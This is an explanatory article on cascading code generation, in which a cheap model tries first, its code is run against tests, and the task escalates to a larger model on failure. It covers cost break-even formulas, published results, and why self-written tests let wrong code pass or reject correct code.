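# Running generated code to decide when to use a larger model, and what passing tests does not prove

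## What does it mean to route by running the code?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write computer programs from a description in ordinary English. Bigger models solve more problems but cost more to use, so anyone with a lot of tasks has to decide which model gets which task. This is called routing. Because code can be run, unlike an essay or a summary, one way to route a coding task is to let a cheap model try first, run the program it writes, and pay for a more capable model only if the run goes badly. The cheap model is called the small model, the more capable one is called the large model, and passing a task from the small model to the large one is called escalation.

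Suppose someone wants a Python function that takes a list of digits and returns the largest number those digits can form. The request includes one example, in which the digits 1, 2 and 3 should give 321. The small model wrongly writes a function that returns the largest digit in the list. The system runs this function on the example, gets 3 instead of 321, and sends the request to a larger model. The larger model writes a function that sorts the digits from highest to lowest and joins them. The system runs this function on the example, gets 321, and gives the function to the user.

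The request is the written part of a specification, which covers everything the code has to do, including things nobody has spelled out, such as what the function should return for an empty list. The example serves as a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program by comparing its result for a known input with the expected result. Python programmers usually write such a check as an assertion, here `assert largest([1, 2, 3]) == 321`. An assertion does nothing if its condition is true and stops the program with an error if it is false, so an automatic system only has to detect the error.

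Nobody has read the code before it runs, so a careful system runs it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* (2025) uses a light version, giving each candidate program its own temporary directory and 180 seconds to run. The time limit is important because without it, a program stuck in an endless loop would never be recorded as a failure.

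The 321 example is a visible test, which the system may use to decide whether to keep the code. Researchers also hold back hidden tests to score the final answer. In the *Zero2Repo* (2026) benchmark, coding agents build whole software projects from a written description of the required behaviour. Each project then gets a single pass or fail from a hidden test suite that never enters the agent's workspace. If a task has no visible tests, a language model can write some from the description. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) does this and still scores the final answer on separate hidden tests.

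*Model Cascading for Code* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces a real case in which the models write their own tests. The task, "Find Max Num", comes from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and the models are WizardCoder-Python with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters. The smallest model wrote three solutions and six assertions, and the system ran every solution against every assertion. It needed a score of at least 9 out of 18 to stop, but got 0, so it moved on to the 13-billion-parameter model, which wrote one solution and two assertions. The solution passed both, so the system returned it and never called the largest model.

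### Why try the small model first

In late October 2026, OpenAI charged a hundred times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna. Astra cost $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $50 per million output tokens, while Luna cost $0.10 and $0.50. Top prices have come down a little since then. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement, from November 2026, lists $8 and $40, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version.

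A model that is a hundred times cheaper per token is not necessarily a hundred times cheaper per task, because models differ in how many tokens they use on the same problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. A small model that needs five long attempts loses some of its price advantage.

Trying a smaller model first is useful only if it can solve some of the problems. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, Chen, Zhu and colleagues found that one of the two smaller WizardCoder models also solved over 90 per cent of the problems that the largest one solved. The models are old and the problems are easy, but this overlap makes the scheme worth trying. All three models failed on the same 33 problems. On problems like these, a system that escalates to the largest model pays for every model and still has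 no correct program.

### Choosing before or after the code exists

A cascade tries models in order of cost and stops at the first output it accepts. An advance router reads the task description and picks one model before any model generates output. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, makes the same distinction and uses "routing" only for the choice made in advance. Other writers use "routing" for both, so a paper that uses the word may be describing either kind of system.

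EllieSQL is an advance router for text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question in English into a database query. *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes it as estimating how complex a question is and using that estimate to choose a cheaper or more expensive pipeline. An advance router given the digits task would probably classify it as easy and choose the small model, so the user would receive the function that returns 3.

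A cascade can catch that mistake because it looks at the output, and it pays for the privilege. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) breaks the cost of one question into parts, which come to

$$C = C_w + C_d + r\,C_s$$

where $C_w$ is the cost of calling the weaker model, $C_d$ the cost of deciding whether to accept its answer, $C_s$ the cost of calling the stronger model, and $r$ is 1 if the system rejects the weaker model's answer and 0 if it accepts. When the decision rests on running code, $C_d$ covers the sandbox, the waiting time and any tests a model had to write. An escalated task costs more than going to the large model directly would have, so the saving has to come from the tasks that stop early.

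### What a run can reveal

"Run the code and see if it works" can mean several checks of very different strength. The execution signal is what happens when the code runs, such as a crash, a timeout, or some tests passing and others failing. The acceptance check is the rule for deciding, from that signal, whether to keep the code. The digits task shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| What the model returns | The weakest check that catches it |
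|---|---|
| An explanation in English, with no code | Is the output well formed? |
| A function with an unclosed bracket | Does it compile, or at least parse? |
| A function with a misspelt variable name | Does it run on an input without an exception? |
| A function that returns the largest digit | Does it pass the visible test, 1, 2, 3 → 321? |
| A function that reverses the list and joins the digits | Does it pass a hidden test, 2, 3, 1 → 321? |
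| A function that sorts correctly but crashes on an empty list | None, unless someone has decided what an empty list should give |

Checking that the output is well formed does not require running it. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), a system that automates machine learning tasks, escalates if the cheaper model keeps breaking the required reply format or keeps choosing the same action. These checks do not show whether the reply contains a valid program, let alone a correct one. A format check can also waste money by calling the large model over a stray delimiter. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of high-performance computing code, classes stray delimiters and natural-language text as "malformed output", a category it marks as one that post-processing can handle.

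Compilation translates source code into something a machine can execute, and it catches syntax errors. In languages such as C++ or Rust, it also catches undeclared names and mismatched types. Python checks much less before the program starts, so the misspelt variable in the table causes no error until its line runs. None of these checks shows whether the program behaves as intended. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a coding session in which an agent rebuilt a feature the project already had and left behind data that nothing ever updated, and the type checker reported no errors.

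A run without an exception shows that nothing crashed on the path the program took, but that path can be very short. A Python file that only defines a function will run without error even if the function is wrong, because the function's body doesn't execute until something calls it. Even with a proper call, the result may be wrong. Benziane and Schepler (2026), in *Reliable Text-to-SQL in Resource-Constrained Settings*, built a cascade that relies on this signal. It returns the result of the first query that runs. If the database reports an error, the same model gets one chance to fix the query before the cascade tries the next model. A user who asked about orders could therefore receive a count of customers if the query ran.

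Visible tests are the first check in the list that compares the code's results with the intended ones, but they cover only the inputs they contain. The list-reversing function passes the 321 test because the example input is in ascending order. One more visible test with the input in a different order would have exposed the error.

A broader hidden test suite samples more inputs, but still only a finite number. *AlgoVeri* (2026) is stricter and requires a verifier to certify the program for all possible inputs. Certification does not rule out cheating or guarantee that the program still uses the intended algorithm, so the pipeline ends with a separate check for both problems.

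Hidden tests fit awkwardly in this list because they are no longer hidden once a system uses them. *HDLFORGE* (Abdollahi, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026), which generates Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, is a published example. Its escalation score combines whether the design compiles, how many style warnings it triggers, how often its outputs match in a short simulation, whether failures recur in the same place, and how many attempts remain. The system escalates if the score falls below a threshold or the attempts run out. But it also runs the official test bench, which defines correctness for the task, inside the loop and stops as soon as a design passes. The resulting accuracy is realistic for a deployed cascade only if the user can supply an equally good test bench.

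Papers use "execution success" and similar terms for different checks on this list, so their success rates can't be compared without knowing what each one counts. In *CRAFTQA* (2026), "executability verification" means that a Python interpreter finds the code valid. Chargeishvili (2026), in *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, reports an execution rate for programs that compile and run, and a separate, stricter measure for programs whose output is right. Benziane and Schepler use "execution accuracy" to mean that a query returns the same results as a reference query, a far stronger condition than their own cascade uses to accept an answer. *Multi-LLM Orchestration for High-Quality Code Generation* accepts a program only if every assertion passes.

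### Signals for text, and where cascades came from

Cascades are older than language models, and the early ones sorted inputs into a fixed set of labels. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) brought them to commercial language models. It used twelve models from five providers, with prices up to two orders of magnitude apart, on three text tasks: reading the direction of the gold price from news headlines, spotting legal sentences that overrule earlier cases, and answering questions about a passage. None of these outputs can be run, so *FrugalGPT* used a trained scorer, a small language model called DistilBERT adapted to take a question and an answer and produce a reliability score between 0 and 1. The system returns the answer if its score clears a threshold and otherwise sends the question to the next model.

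A search over training data picks the models, their order and the thresholds, within a budget. For the headlines task, the resulting order was GPT-J, with answers accepted if they scored above 0.96, then J1-L with a threshold of 0.37, and finally GPT-4. A score far too low to accept an answer from GPT-J could therefore be high enough to accept one from J1-L. The reported savings are up to 98 per cent at matched accuracy, measured on text rather than code.

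Later cascades have used other signals. Bouchard tests small trained predictors and scores computed from token probabilities, which are the probabilities the model assigned to each word it wrote. He leaves out three other signals because they need extra model calls: asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree, asking the model how confident it is, and asking another model to judge. The model's stated confidence looks like the weakest of these. *Doing More with Less*, a survey of routing methods by Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues (2025), cites findings that models' stated confidence is too high and that routing on it at best matches random routing.

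All of these methods estimate whether an answer is right, using its text or the model that produced it. Running the code shows what the program actually does. If it returns 3 when the correct output is 321, no choice of threshold changes that result. However, the estimates concern the whole answer, while running the code shows only how it behaves on the inputs the system tried.

Varangot-Reille and colleagues list code execution as a separate routing strategy, in which "success, rather than uncertainty, serves to guide routing." They classify it as a cascade strategy, because the code has to be generated before anyone can run it, and as a "high-resource" one, because a single query may need several full generations.

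The classification is useful, but the one system they file under it fits imperfectly because a model judged success, although running the code supplied much of the evidence. In *EcoAssistant* (Zhang, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), models wrote code to fetch weather, stock prices and places from online services. Each model exchanged up to five turns with a program that ran its code and returned the output or the error, and unresolved queries went to the next, more expensive model. Questions about today's weather have no stored correct answer to test against, so in the experiments GPT-4 stood in for the user, read the whole conversation and judged whether the system had handled the query.

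### Two ways for the check to be wrong

A false acceptance is wrong code that passes the acceptance check. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes how one can arise. The specification required default parameter values to work in both anonymous and named functions. The model's code handled the anonymous form, `func (a = 1)`, and every test the model wrote used that form. The code did not handle the named form, `func f(a = 1)`, and failed both hidden test suites. The model had no larger model to fall back on, but a cascade that relied on the same tests would have kept the code.

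A false rejection is correct code that fails the check. The scoring rule of Chen, Zhu and colleagues can produce one even when every test is correct. A solution's score is the number of assertions it passes, multiplied by the largest number of solutions that pass any one of those assertions. With three solutions and six correct assertions, as in the first round of the "Find Max Num" trace, a correct solution that passes all six scores only 6 × 1 = 6 if the other two fail every assertion. The system requires a score of 9, so it rejects the correct solution and calls a larger model.

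A false rejection costs money, but the larger model may well still return correct code. A false acceptance ends the process and gives the user wrong code, and the system records it as a success.

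## How does escalation on failure work, and how much does it save?

Berlanga, in *A Contextual Bandit for Cheap-vs-Expensive Code Generation*, a student report for a Stanford course, calls the simplest cascade for code "cheap-then-escalate". It has two models and works through these steps for each task:

1. Send the task description to the small model and extract the code from its reply.
2. Run the code on the visible tests in a sandbox, with a time limit.
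3. Read the result. A wrong output, an exception or a timeout counts as a failure.
4. If every visible test passed, return the small model's code and stop.
5. Otherwise call the large model and return its code.

Berlanga allows ten seconds per test. EvalPlus, a toolkit for testing generated Python code, sets its limit to a multiple of the time a known correct solution takes (four by default), with a minimum of one second. A deployed cascade rarely has a correct solution to time, so its developers have to guess a limit, and one that is too low rejects correct but slow programs.

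The rule in step 4 is strict, since one failed test is enough to escalate. *PaT* (Yoon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule because a cascade must either accept a program or escalate. Other methods rank several candidate programs by how well they agree with one another, which works well for choosing the best candidate, but that candidate can still be wrong.

### What the large model receives

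In Berlanga's experiments, the large model gets only the original task. Berlanga saved one program per model per task and replayed them, so the large model's answer could not depend on how the small model had failed. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) also start the large model from the original task and discard the small model's edits and test output.

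Abdollahi and colleagues pass on more. Their large model receives the specification, a summary of the failures with the parts of the circuit most likely to blame, and the small tests that the system has built up from earlier mistakes. (Their small model also gets several chances to repair its own code first.)

In *PaT* the large model mostly plans. After a failure, it writes a top-level function and describes the helper functions it needs, and the small model writes those. On four sets of short Python problems, with tests written by the model itself, an 8-billion-parameter model with a 32-billion-parameter planner averaged 87.39 per cent accuracy. Using the larger model for both jobs gave 88.37 per cent, and the mixed pair cost 31 per cent as much. But using the larger model for both jobs costs about five times as much as asking it once. Compared with a single attempt by the larger model,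 which scores 83.35 per cent, the mixed pair is more accurate but costs roughly 1.6 times as much.

### The break-even point

Averaged over many tasks, the $r$ in the earlier cost formula becomes the escalation rate, $e$. If $s$ is the average cost of the small model's attempt, $v$ the cost of running the code and $b$ the average cost of the large model's attempt, the mean cost per task is

$$s + v + e\,b$$

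Always using the large model costs $b$ per task. The cascade is cheaper when $s + v + e\,b < b$, which rearranges to

$$e < 1 - \frac{s + v}{b}$$

Suppose the small model costs 1 unit per task, running the code costs 0.1, the large model costs 10, and 30 per cent of tasks escalate. An accepted task costs 1.1 and an escalated one costs 11.1. The mean cost is 1 + 0.1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.1, which is 59 per cent less than using the large model for every task. The break-even escalation rate is 1 − 1.1/10 = 0.89, so the cascade would still save a little if 85 per cent of tasks escalated.

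The break-even escalation rate depends mostly on the price ratio between the two models. If the large model cost a hundred times as much as the small one and running the code cost almost nothing, the cascade would break even with about 99% of tasks escalated. If the large model cost only twice as much, the cascade would lose money once more than half the tasks escalated.

The formula does not include correctness, so a check that accepts everything has an escalation rate of zero and the lowest possible cost. Gandhi, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation*, tested a fairly lax check, calling the stronger model only if the weaker one failed to produce a valid patch, meaning a set of code changes in the right format. This was the best of their strategies at low budgets, but at higher budgets it worked better to have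 the stronger model go first and the weaker one fix the formatting.

### An early system: EcoAssistant

EcoAssistant, a system by Zhang and colleagues, answers questions by writing code that calls online services. It tried up to three models in order: LLAMA-2-13B-chat, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues counted LLAMA-2-13B-chat as free because they could host it themselves. They sampled 100 queries in each of three domains and compared this cascade with GPT-4 alone, which could also use the code executor.

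| Domain | GPT-4 alone | Three-model cascade | Cascade with reuse of past solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 85.0%, $12.58 | 91.7%, $5.97 | 97.0%, $3.33 |
| Weather | 87.3%, $10.73 | 91.7%, $5.89 | 98.0%, $2.24 |
| Stock prices | 59.3%, $18.49 | 66.3%, $15.10 | 85.0%, $6.70 |

In the last column, the system also stores code that worked and shows the closest match to the model handling a new query, so a cheap model can copy from GPT-4's earlier successes. Much of the saving comes from this reuse. The cascade by itself cut costs by 53 per cent on places, 45 per cent on weather and 18 per cent on stock prices. The saving was smallest on stock prices because GPT-3.5-turbo, working alone, succeeded on only 17 per cent of those queries, against 39 and 46 per cent in the other two domains.

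This cascade used GPT-4's verdict on each conversation, rather than whether the code ran without errors, to decide when to stop. The success rates in the table come from the same verdicts. People rechecked a mixed sample of 100 queries and found that 15 to 34 per cent of the conversations GPT-4 had passed were failures, depending on the system that produced them.

Those mistakes wiped out the benefit of the plain cascade. When GPT-4's judgement alone triggered escalation, and people scored the results, a cascade of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 succeeded on 54 per cent of the queries for $12.99. GPT-4 alone succeeded on 59 per cent for $13.77. The cascade was also slower, taking 8,993 seconds against 5,272. When people told the system whether each answer was right, the same cascade succeeded on 63 per cent for $11.84. Reusing past solutions raised the automatic version's success rate to 72 per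 cent and cut its cost to $5.78.

### Tests as the only trigger

Berlanga removed the judge and relied on tests. The first experiment used 427 tasks from a cleaned-up version of MBPP. The small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ran locally, and the large one was Qwen 3.7 Max. One assertion from each task was visible and the rest were hidden. The cascade escalated 16.9 per cent of tasks, and 95.8 per cent of its final programs passed the hidden tests. It cost 25.7 per cent as much as always calling the large model.

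Berlanga then moved to HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP to which EvalPlus has added many more tests. He used the original tests (the base tests) to decide whether to escalate, and the enlarged set (the plus tests) to score the result. He first tried a 14-billion-parameter model as the large model, but it was barely better than the small model on MBPP+ and slightly worse on HumanEval+, so there was nothing to gain by escalating to it. He replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

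| Benchmark | Policy | Pass rate | Cost (Sonnet alone = 1) | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Small model alone | 79.3% | 0 | 0% |
| | Sonnet alone | 91.5% | 1 | 100% |
| | Cascade | 91.5% | 0.192 | 14.6% |
| | Hindsight oracle | 93.3% | 0.187 | 14.0% |
| MBPP+ | Small model alone | 72.5% | 0 | 0% |
| | Sonnet alone | 82.3% | 1 | 100% |
| | Cascade | 82.5% | 0.229 | 17.7% |
| | Hindsight oracle | 86.2% | 0.153 | 13.8% |

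The hindsight oracle picks the better model for each task after looking at both models' hidden results. No real system could do this, so the oracle's score is the upper limit for any rule that chooses between these two sets of answers. The cascade matches Sonnet at about a fifth of the cost, but on MBPP+ it scores 3.7 points below the oracle.

The relative costs in the table are higher than the escalation rates because the large model's answers cost more than usual on the tasks that escalate. Berlanga counted local inference as free, so $s$ and $v$ are zero and the formula gives a relative cost equal to $e$, or 0.177 on MBPP+, but the table lists 0.229. Sonnet's answers to escalated tasks cost about 1.3 times its usual answer, and on the first benchmark Qwen 3.7 Max's cost about 1.5 times. So $b$ in the term $e\,b$ should be the large model's average cost on escalated tasks. In the worked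 example, a 30 per cent premium on those tasks raises the mean cost from 4.1 to 5.0.

The assumption that the small model is free matters more. Berlanga checked what happens if a local attempt costs up to 20 per cent of an average call to the large model. The pass rate stays the same because the escalation rule doesn't depend on price, but at 20 per cent the relative cost on the first benchmark rises from 0.257 to about 0.457. The sums are also tiny. Running Sonnet on every HumanEval+ and MBPP+ task cost 75 cents in total, so the cascade saved roughly 60 cents, not counting the cost of the machine that ran the small model.

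Berlanga set out to train a router but found the simple rule hard to beat. An advance router that used features of the task description, such as its length, did much worse. Berlanga scored each policy by its pass rate minus a penalty for cost. At one setting of that penalty, the advance router scored 0.150 below the hindsight oracle, while the cascade scored 0.051 below it.

A second router, a 0.8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to decide whether to escalate, did better because its input included the small model's code and test results. Its best training run passed 96.1 per cent of held-out MBPP tasks at a cost of 0.224, slightly better than the rule on both counts. But unlike the rule, the router relies on a threshold. When Berlanga tested the router from that run on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, it escalated only 2.6 per cent of tasks and passed 76.0 per cent, because the threshold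 suited MBPP. Resetting the threshold on half of the new tasks raised the pass rate to 89.1 per cent on the other half.

### The wrong answers the cascade kept

On MBPP+ the small model was wrong on 27.5 per cent of tasks, but the cascade escalated only 17.7 per cent. On the remaining tasks it got wrong, about 10 per cent of the total, its program passed the base tests and went to the user.

This subtraction works only if every escalated program was wrong. Under this scoring, every one was, because EvalPlus computes the plus score on the base tests and the extra tests together. A program that fails a base test therefore fails the plus tests too, so false rejections cannot occur. Berlanga doesn't report the number of kept errors, but we can calculate it from the percentages in the table.

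| | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 164 | 378 |
| Small model wrong | 34 | 104 |
| Escalated | 24 | 67 |
| Escalated and solved by Sonnet | 20 | 38 |
| Wrong answers kept | 10 | 37 |
| Kept, though Sonnet had the right answer | 3 | 14 |
| Solved by the small model but not by Sonnet | 3 | 15 |
| Solved by the cascade | 150 | 312 |
| Solved by Sonnet alone | 150 | 311 |

The cascade matches the large model, Sonnet, even though it keeps 37 wrong answers from the small model. Sonnet would have solved only 14 of those 37 tasks, and the cascade also keeps 15 correct programs from the small model on tasks that Sonnet got wrong. These losses and gains nearly cancel, so the cascade finishes one task ahead of Sonnet on MBPP+ and level with it on HumanEval+. That balance isn't guaranteed, because a large model that solved nearly everything the small one solved, plus many more tasks, would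 outperform the cascade.

The equal scores also don't show that 37 of the cascade's 66 wrong answers on MBPP+ came with a record of passing every test the system ran. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) calls the share of wrong answers that a check accepts its blind-spot rate. The paper, which studied maths problems checked by language models, points out that this rate cannot be calculated from the check's own verdicts. The base tests accepted 37 of the 104 wrong answers they checked on MBPP+, a rate of 36 per cent. On HumanEval+ the rate was 29 per cent.

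The blind spot also makes the cascade look cheaper. If $q$ is the small model's error rate, $m$ the share of its errors that the check misses, and $f$ the share of its correct programs that the check rejects, then

$$e = q(1 - m) + (1 - q)f$$

On MBPP+, $f$ is zero and the formula gives 0.275 × 0.644 = 0.177, as in the table. A perfect check would have escalated all 104 wrong programs and raised the pass rate to the oracle's 86.2 per cent. It would also have added the cost of 37 more calls to Sonnet, so part of the reported saving comes from failing to escalate wrong programs.

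For the same reason, a low escalation rate is weak evidence that the small model is performing well. Abdollahi and colleagues added their escalation rule to an existing Verilog generator, AutoVCoder. On one benchmark, it escalated 14.8 per cent of tasks and raised the pass rate from 46.9 to 51.5 per cent. They interpret low escalation rates like this one as a sign that the large model is reserved for hard problems. But 48.5 per cent of tasks still failed. Even if every escalated task was among those failures, about 34 per cent of all tasks failed without being sent to the large model.

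### Larger tasks

Short Python exercises suit a cascade because small models solve most of them. Zhou and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software repositories, where a coding agent has to explore the project, edit it and run tests over many steps. They recorded separate runs of GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7, with 355 billion, and worked out what a cascade would have done on the 466 tasks with complete recordings from both models.

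The cascade used 2,160 GPU-hours against 2,585 for the large model alone, saving 16.4 per cent. That is far less than Berlanga's 77 to 81 per cent on HumanEval+ and MBPP+. One reason is that the small model solved only about 43 per cent of the issues (62 per cent of the easy ones, 36 per cent of the medium and 2 per cent of the hard), so more than half would have gone to the large model. The small model's failed attempts also added to the GPU-hours this time. Tools, including running the code, took less than 5 per cent of the total time.

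The cascade resolved 73.4 per cent of the issues, and the large model alone resolved 71.2 per cent. The cascade could not have done worse than the large model, because its acceptance check was the benchmark's own scoring tests. A cascade with that check keeps the small model's answer only if it will be scored as correct, so it solves every task that either model solves. As with HDLFORGE's official test bench, the results apply only to users who already have such tests.

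The cascade takes longer than the large model alone, which averaged 41.6 minutes per task. It took 84.5 minutes when the small model had up to two hours, the setting that saved the most, and 65.5 minutes when the small model had up to half an hour. Zhou and colleagues recommend the method for background work and advise against it when a programmer is waiting for the result.

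## What happens when the model must write its own tests?

The cascades in Berlanga's experiments ran tests that came with the benchmarks, but most requests for code don't include tests. Someone who asks a coding assistant for a function describes it in a sentence or two, perhaps with one example. The usual substitute is to have the model write the tests, but then the tests can be wrong as well as the code.

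### CodeT: choosing among many solutions

The scoring in later cascades comes from CodeT, a method for picking one program out of many. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, started from the problem that an early OpenAI coding model often wrote a correct program when given many attempts, but the correct one was hard to find. The model solved 33.5 per cent of HumanEval problems with one attempt each, but with 100 attempts each, at least one was correct for 77.4 per cent of the problems.

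CodeT works as follows:

1. Remove any worked examples from the task description, so that the model can't copy them into its tests.
2. Sample many solutions (100 per problem on HumanEval and MBPP).
3. Show the same model the function's header with an empty body, a comment about checking the function's correctness and the word `assert`, and let it continue. Repeat this 100 times and keep up to five assertions each time.
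4. Run every solution on every assertion.
5. Group the solutions that pass exactly the same assertions. A group's score is the number of solutions in it multiplied by the number of assertions they pass. Return any solution from the top group.

Suppose the task is to square a number. Two solutions pass the same three assertions, so their group scores 2 × 3 = 6. Another solution passes four assertions, but no other solution passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. CodeT picks one of the pair, on the assumption that wrong programs tend to be wrong in different ways and so rarely agree by chance.

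With the strongest model tested, CodeT raised accuracy from 47.0 to 65.8 per cent on HumanEval and from 58.1 to 67.7 per cent on MBPP. On much harder competition problems, accuracy rose only from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent. CodeT always returns a solution, even if every candidate is bad, so a cascade can't use it to decide when to escalate.

### From a ranking to a decision

*Model Cascading for Code* adds a pass mark. Each model in the cascade writes $k$ solutions and $k$ blocks of tests, with up to $l$ assertions per block. The system pools the assertions, $N$ in total, and runs every solution on all of them. It scores each solution as described earlier, multiplying the number of assertions passed ($n_s$) by the most solutions that pass any one of them ($n_t$), and accepts the best solution if

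$$n_s \times n_t \ge \theta\,k\,N$$

The highest possible score is $kN$, and the threshold $\theta$ is the fraction of that score the solution must reach. The last model has no threshold, so the system returns that model's best solution.

In the earlier "Find Max Num" trace, $\theta$ was 0.5, so the smallest model's pass mark was 0.5 × 3 × 6 = 9. If one of its solutions had passed five assertions and another had passed one of the same five, the score would have been 5 × 2 = 10 and the cascade would have stopped at that model.

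For the middle model, with one solution and two assertions, the pass mark fell to 0.5 × 1 × 2 = 1. This second check was very lenient, because the solution needed to pass only one of the two assertions and there were no other solutions for it to agree with.

To choose the settings, Chen and colleagues tried every valid combination on 30 per cent of each benchmark's problems. Each model could write 1, 3, 5 or 10 solutions with up to two or four assertions per block, return a single untested solution, or be skipped. The threshold ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They kept the combinations that no other combination beat on both cost and accuracy, then measured those on the remaining 70 per cent. An operator could pick whichever one fitted the budget. The method does not need tests supplied with a new request, but tuning it requires a sample of similar problems with reliable tests.

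### What the cascade saved

| Model family | HumanEval | MBPP | APPS, introductory problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-Python, 7 to 34 billion parameters | 17.4% | 30.8% | 16.2% |
| WizardCoder, 1 to 15 billion | 11.5% | 11.4% | −1.6% |
| Codegen, 350 million to 16 billion | 70.0% | 39.5% | Not tested |

The paper's headline figures are an average saving of 26 per cent and a best case of 70 per cent, though the eight results in the table average 24.4 per cent. The savings are relative to the average cost of all the single-model plans that reached about the same accuracy. This baseline is easy to beat because it represents someone who picks one model, and a number of solutions and tests, more or less at random. Berlanga's savings were relative to one call to the large model, so the figures aren't comparable. The cascade still did clearly better with WizardCoder-Python than single-model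 plans tuned on the same 30 per cent of problems, but its advantage was smaller with the other two model families.

The best case comes from a weak family. The largest Codegen model solved only 30.5 per cent of HumanEval in one attempt.

The small loss on APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites, came from including the smallest WizardCoder model. It solved only 3.9 per cent of these problems, so nearly all its work was wasted, and its wrong answers sometimes passed its wrong tests. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving out any model with accuracy below 10 per cent.

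A stricter threshold can lower accuracy. With WizardCoder-Python on HumanEval, accuracy peaked at 76.7 per cent with $\theta$ = 0.8. In this setting, the smallest model wrote five solutions and up to 20 assertions. At $\theta$ = 1.0, a solution has to pass all 20, so one wrong assertion blocks every correct solution. The task then moves up the cascade and may end with the largest model, which wrote one untested solution and by itself solved only 72.6 per cent of the problems. At $\theta$ = 0.8, a solution can be accepted after passing 16 of 20 assertions, provided all five solutions pass at least one of the same assertions. A false rejection can therefore lower accuracy as well as add cost, if the small model was right and the large one is wrong.

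In most settings the best threshold was 0.9 or 1.0, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the models wrote accurate tests. But the HumanEval and APPS descriptions contain worked examples, and this system, unlike CodeT, left them in. A model could copy these examples into its first assertions, and some of the "self-generated" tests were such copies. Mistakes were more common in the third and fourth assertions. MBPP has no such examples, and there the weaker model families did better with lower thresholds.

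### Invalid tests and weak tests

A self-generated test can fail in more than one way. Suppose that, in the earlier task of finding the largest number a list of digits can form, the small model's function wrongly returns the largest digit.

| Assertion | Correct function | Function that returns the largest digit |
|---|---|---|
| `largest([2, 3, 1]) == 321` | Passes | Fails |
| `largest([7]) == 7` | Passes | Passes |
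| `largest([2, 3, 1]) == 312` | Fails | Fails |
| `largest([2, 3, 1]) == 3` | Fails | Passes |

Only the top assertion accepts the correct function and rejects the wrong one. The assertion about 7 is valid but weak. Its expected output is right, but the wrong function also passes, which leads to false acceptance. The assertion with 312 is invalid because its expected output is wrong, so it leads to false rejection. The bottom assertion is also invalid, and it is worse because it rejects the correct function and accepts the wrong one. The CodeT paper calls such a test "toxic".

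Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied weak tests separately from invalid ones. They looked at repairs to programs that had stopped giving the right results after a software update. The old program, run on the old software, supplied the expected outputs, so no model could get them wrong. Tests on typical inputs still accepted 41 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one input aimed at the behaviour the update had changed cut this to 6.5 per cent.

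Models rarely write tests that check nothing. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests written by Qwen3-235B, and only 0.06 per cent contained a trivial `assert True`. Another 7.2 per cent had no assertion and could fail only if the program crashed. The tests tended to split into those that most programs passed and those that most programs failed. The paper suggests that the second group covers edge cases, but some of those tests may have wrong expected outputs, which would produce the same failures.

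### How reliable are the tests that current models write?

Codegen and WizardCoder date from 2022 and 2023, and today's models write far better code. Self-generated tests are still used, for instance in Yoon and colleagues' PaT.

A small model may be unable to write tests that run. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model produced usable tests for 75 per cent of MBPP+ tasks but for none of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a harder benchmark. Qwen3.6 in its usual 16-bit format produced them for 75.4 per cent of LiveCodeBench tasks. Without usable tests, a cascade has to pass the task to the larger model or accept the code unchecked.

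Even when model-written tests run, they often have wrong expected outputs. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) checked model-written tests against known correct solutions and found that 70.8 per cent were valid on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. If mistakes were independent, four such tests would all be valid only a quarter of the time. Mistakes probably cluster on hard problems, so the real share should be higher. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) cites an earlier finding that often between 34 and 62 per cent of a model's unit tests are invalid.

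For a strict cascade, the validity of the whole test suite matters more than that of each test, because one invalid test is enough to reject correct code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had four models write test suites for changes to real Python projects, using only the written specification. They then ran each suite on the developers' own correct code. Claude Fable 5's suites accepted it 55.9 per cent of the time, GLM-5.2's 42.2 per cent, Kimi K3's 35.5 per cent and GPT-5.6's 30.1 per cent. These rates are low partly because 11 to 24 per cent of the suites wouldn't run. A cascade that required a full pass would therefore escalate 44 to 70 per cent of correct programs.

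The same suites rejected between 13 and 84 per cent of wrong code. Those figures are uncertain because each model's wrong code came from only 7 to 20 projects.

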